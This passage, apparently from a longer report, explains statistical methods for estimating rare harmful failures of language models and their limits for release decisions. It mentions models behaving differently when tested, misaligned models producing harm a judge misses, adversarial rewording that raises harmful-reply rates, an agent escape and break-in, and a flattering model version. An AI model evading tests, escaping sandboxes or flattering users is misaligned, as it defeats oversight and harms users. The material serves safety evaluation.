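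A limited release has a similar problem. If a service has 100 million uses a day, a week's release to 1 percent of them covers seven million uses. A failure that occurs once in ten million uses would occur 0.7 times on average, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.7), or about 50 percent. After full release, the same failure would occur about ten times a day.

| Failure occurs once in | Chance that the trial week shows none | Failures after full release |
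|---|---|---|
| 1 million uses | 0.1% | 100 a day |
| 10 million uses | 50% | 10 a day |
| 100 million uses | 93% | 1 a day |
| 1 billion uses | 99.3% | 1 every ten days |

A trial week without failures is weak evidence that failures won't be frequent after full release. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 2.3 million messages, which would mean 43 failures a day at full release. OpenAI's simulated deployments can't detect failures this rare either, since the lowest rate they can measure is about one in 200,000 messages.

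These calculations also assume that failures occur independently and at random. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models' failures follow systematic patterns. If all the failures come from one unusual kind of request, a trial whose users never make such a request will miss them, however many cases it covers.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Researchers have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request a thousand times and then answer it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. In an ordinary test, a refusal counts as a pass whether the request had a 2 percent chance of producing a harmful answer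 or a one-in-a-billion chance, but measuring the elicitation probability shows the difference.

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of requests from the same source as the requests expected in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of requests that score above ψ.
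5. Extend the line to the point where that share is 1 in n. This gives the score that the riskiest of n requests should reach.

In symbols, the line and the forecast are

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, so ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It means that the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

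Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used small samples to forecast the highest risk in samples of up to 90,000. Most tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, 72 percent of forecasts were that close.

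The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute errors were all below 0.02.

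In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a developer needs, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide where to look, but a developer who relied on the forecasts to approve a release would be wrong one time in four.

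### Rare replies to a single request

Sampling complete answers takes a lot of computation because each request may need thousands of tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes less computation. The paper first shows why a single try is misleading. The researchers gave five small public models 313 openly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

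To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. This version produces harmful replies far more often. The researchers then correct for the exaggeration by weighting each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With k sampled replies, the estimate is

(1/k) × sum over harmful replies of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

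Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version writes it once in five. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 tries, the unsafe version writes the reply about 100 times, and 100 × 0.0005 / 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With the original model, 500 tries would produce no such reply 95 percent of the time.

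Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed about 500 to estimate rates near one in 10,000. However, they could check their estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and they left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful reply. The accuracy of the estimates for rates of one in ten million is therefore unknown.

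Importance sampling is also unreliable when the unsafe version seldom produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes. Most samples miss that failure, so the estimate is usually too low, but the few that include it get very large weights and can make the estimate far too high. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no second model. They sample only from the original and repeatedly shift their effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the failure.

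Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model. It relies on another model to judge which replies are harmful, so, as with OpenAI's graders, false positives can outnumber the truly harmful replies when those are rare.

### Failure types missing from the test

Both kinds of estimate depend on which requests the researchers test. If one request in 100,000 is of an unusual type that makes a model fail half the time, a test set of 1,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of containing none. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would receive 1,000 of that type daily and fail on about 500. In a test set with none, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary requests, so a line through them would not reveal the unusual type.

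Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper they have since retitled *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this error mathematically. They break the gap between the forecast and the true highest score into parts:

forecast − true value = sampling bias + curvature − missing types + remainder

Fitting a line to a handful of top scores causes the sampling bias, which makes the forecast too high in nearly all realistic settings. That fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their method underestimated the risk only about a third of the time. The curvature term is positive or negative depending on how the true tail bends. If deployment contains a risky type of request that the test set lacks, the term for missing types makes the forecast too low and can outweigh the sampling bias. Otherwise, that term is zero.

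This problem has also appeared in an experiment. Schwarzer and Niekum took real conversations marked as toxic from WildChat and measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with a word from a blocklist. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The first word of a reply is a crude measure and all the conversations came from one collection, but such consistent underestimates are a good reason not to rely on the built-in bias for safety.

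To fix this, they train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They randomly split a large set of tasks into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set, use the fit set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and use the squared forecast error as a training loss. They draw new random splits throughout training so that the model can't simply adapt to one.

A model's failures can also become easier to predict because the model gets worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a forbidden answer rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Their main method therefore discards any part of a training update that would directly raise a task's risk score.

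They tested the method on a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. Adversarial prompts made up 0.32 percent of prompts, so a fit set of 44 had about an 87 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three on average. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts and correcting the forecast afterwards each reduced it by less than a factor of six. Both kinds of training also made the model much safer. In a separate check of 8,064 sampled replies, an untrained model leaked the password 388 times and neither trained model leaked it.

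The remedy works only if the training sets already contain the rare type of request. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum knew the adversarial prompts and had put them in the training sets. A developer can use the method to make forecasts from small test sets more reliable for known kinds of failure, but can't expect it to fix a kind that nobody has sampled. The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. In their first attempts on the toxic WildChat conversations, training ruined the models' replies. A gentler version reduced the forecast error on those conversations by a factor of 3.2 and left normal replies intact.

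### Estimating without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the risk of a catastrophe without having to find a request that causes one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that as failures become rarer, searching for one can become impractical, even though users or attackers may later come across one. The paper proposes estimating the probability of failure from the model's internal structure instead.

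In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active one time in 100. The estimated chance is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing. But this estimate depends heavily on the features being independent. If one cause always activated all 20 together, the chance would be one in 100.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two approaches on very small models. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and established the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could then run the model only 65,536 times. One method splits the model's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples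 into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the output, generally did better still.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods had not surpassed importance sampling and that it doesn't know how to build the catastrophe detector the approach needs. For now, the approach is a research programme, and a company could not use it to approve a release.

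### Where the forecasts' assumptions fail

Extrapolation requires a smooth tail, so that the risks already measured predict the higher ones. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, and argue that reaching billions of requests means extending the line only slightly further. That extension is short on a logarithmic plot, but each further factor of ten makes it more likely that the service will receive a type of request that wasn't in the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the tails of four measures on WildChat conversations had very different shapes, so a developer can't assume that an extrapolation that worked for one behaviour will work for another.

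The sample also has to represent future use. Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen requests, but their test was easy. They randomly split 7,725 reworded versions of 309 requests, with 30 percent for evaluation and 70 percent for "deployment". The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large, and most of its requests probably had a rewording in the evaluation set. Real users bring new topics and give agents new tools. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme risks, if the deployment is large enough. A developer could therefore find no difference between test traffic and live traffic and still get a badly wrong forecast.

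*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour. The researchers generate prompts by a fixed random procedure, keep the most extreme share of prompts at each of several stages, and multiply the shares. If each stage keeps a tenth, six stages reach one in a million. The method needs no access to the model's internals and can work with as few as 200 evaluations, but the estimates vary substantially with the prompt procedure. The researchers warn that their results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

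None of these forecasts covers an adversary who learns from each attempt. An attacker chooses which requests to send, and can repeat one that has a one in 10,000 chance of working. After 10,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent, unless somebody blocks the account. Rewording the request is faster, as Angell and colleagues found when they had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one request, the most effective version raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too small to verify, but the researchers confirmed with ordinary sampling that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful replies sooner. If somebody publishes a wording that works, a failure that used to happen once in a billion requests can quickly become common.

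The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, all the elicitation probabilities will be too low, but a straight line through them will still look convincing. The Alignment Research Center hopes that such a model would occasionally mistake a real situation for a test or the reverse, so that a sensitive enough estimate would show a higher risk than for a harmless model. Existing methods are far from sensitive enough to do this on large models. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge doesn't recognise.

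### Near misses and stress tests

When a company can't measure the rate of a failure, it can look at near misses, cases in which something went wrong but another safeguard or luck prevented the harm. An elicitation probability measures near misses, since it shows how close a refused request came to succeeding.

Near misses are less informative than they seem, however. Suppose that a million agent sessions include 200 in which an agent attempts a forbidden action and something stops it, and that none causes harm. The rate of harm is

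rate of near misses × share of near misses that end in harm

By the rule of three, the share of near misses that lead to harm could be as high as 3/200, so the upper limit on the rate of harm is (200/1,000,000) × (3/200), or 3 in a million sessions. The company would have got the same limit by ignoring the near misses and applying the rule to the million harmless sessions.

The near misses become useful when the company measures that share separately, by recreating them in a closed environment and counting how often the remaining safeguards fail. If 3,000 realistic reconstructions end without harm, the share is probably below 0.1 percent, and the upper limit on the rate of harm falls by a factor of 15, to one in five million. This limit applies only to harm that begins the way the recorded near misses did. It also depends on the company recognising near misses, which OpenAI's monitoring didn't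 always do before the escape of 20 September.

A company that fixes the cause of every near miss will see fewer of them. But a rare disaster with a different cause remains just as likely, and the cleaner record may make people less alert to it.

Deliberate stress tests can find failures that would not appear in a trial of ordinary use, for instance by disabling one safeguard at a time or giving an agent an impossible task and a tempting way to cheat. They don't show how often those failures would happen in deployment. Jones and colleagues point out that a determined search can find failures too rare to matter and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. A company may not need to know the rate to prevent severe harm. If testers show that an agent can delete a customer's backups, the company can remove its permission to do so without working out how often it would happen.

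### Limits on damage and the ability to reverse it

Capping the damage from each failure helps even when the failure rate is unknown. If software outside the model limits an agent's spending to $50 per task, the 43 daily failures that a failure-free trial week can't rule out would cost at most $2,150 a day. The cap must be beyond the agent's control, which OpenAI's sandbox in July was not. Some harms can't be capped this way, because a single answer may contain all the information an attacker needs.

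Staged releases work well when the company can reverse the harm or each failure does limited damage. A failure might occur once in ten million uses, and the company might need two days after the first one to notice it and roll back the change.

| | Release to everyone | Release to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the first failure | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Further failures before the rollback | 20 | 0.2 |
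| Total failures | 21 | 1.2 |

The limited release prevents about 94 percent of the failures, all of them after the first. At either pace, the first failure happens after ten million uses on average. If it is an irreversible disaster, the limited release only delays it by about ten days, unless the company uses that time to find the problem.

A trial is almost no help with even rarer disasters. If a catastrophe occurs once in 100 billion uses, a week's release to 1 percent of users has a 0.007 percent chance of showing it, while a year of full use has a 31 percent chance of causing it. A clean trial is almost certain whether or not the system is safe, so the company should be about as worried after the trial as before.

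The effects of a bad update can also be harder for users to reverse than for the developer. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a user who had left a job or stopped taking medication on the flattering version's advice couldn't undo that decision so easily.

Staging can still reduce the risk of an irreversible event if warnings come first. If near misses are 200 times as common as the disaster, about 200 of them will occur on average before it, whether the release is full or staged. The company would have 2.4 hours to recognise and understand them in a full release, compared with ten days in a release to 1 percent. The extra time helps only if someone has the authority to stop the release because of a near miss, before any harm. OpenAI had two weeks' warning before the Hugging Face break-in, and its tests were still running when the break-in began.
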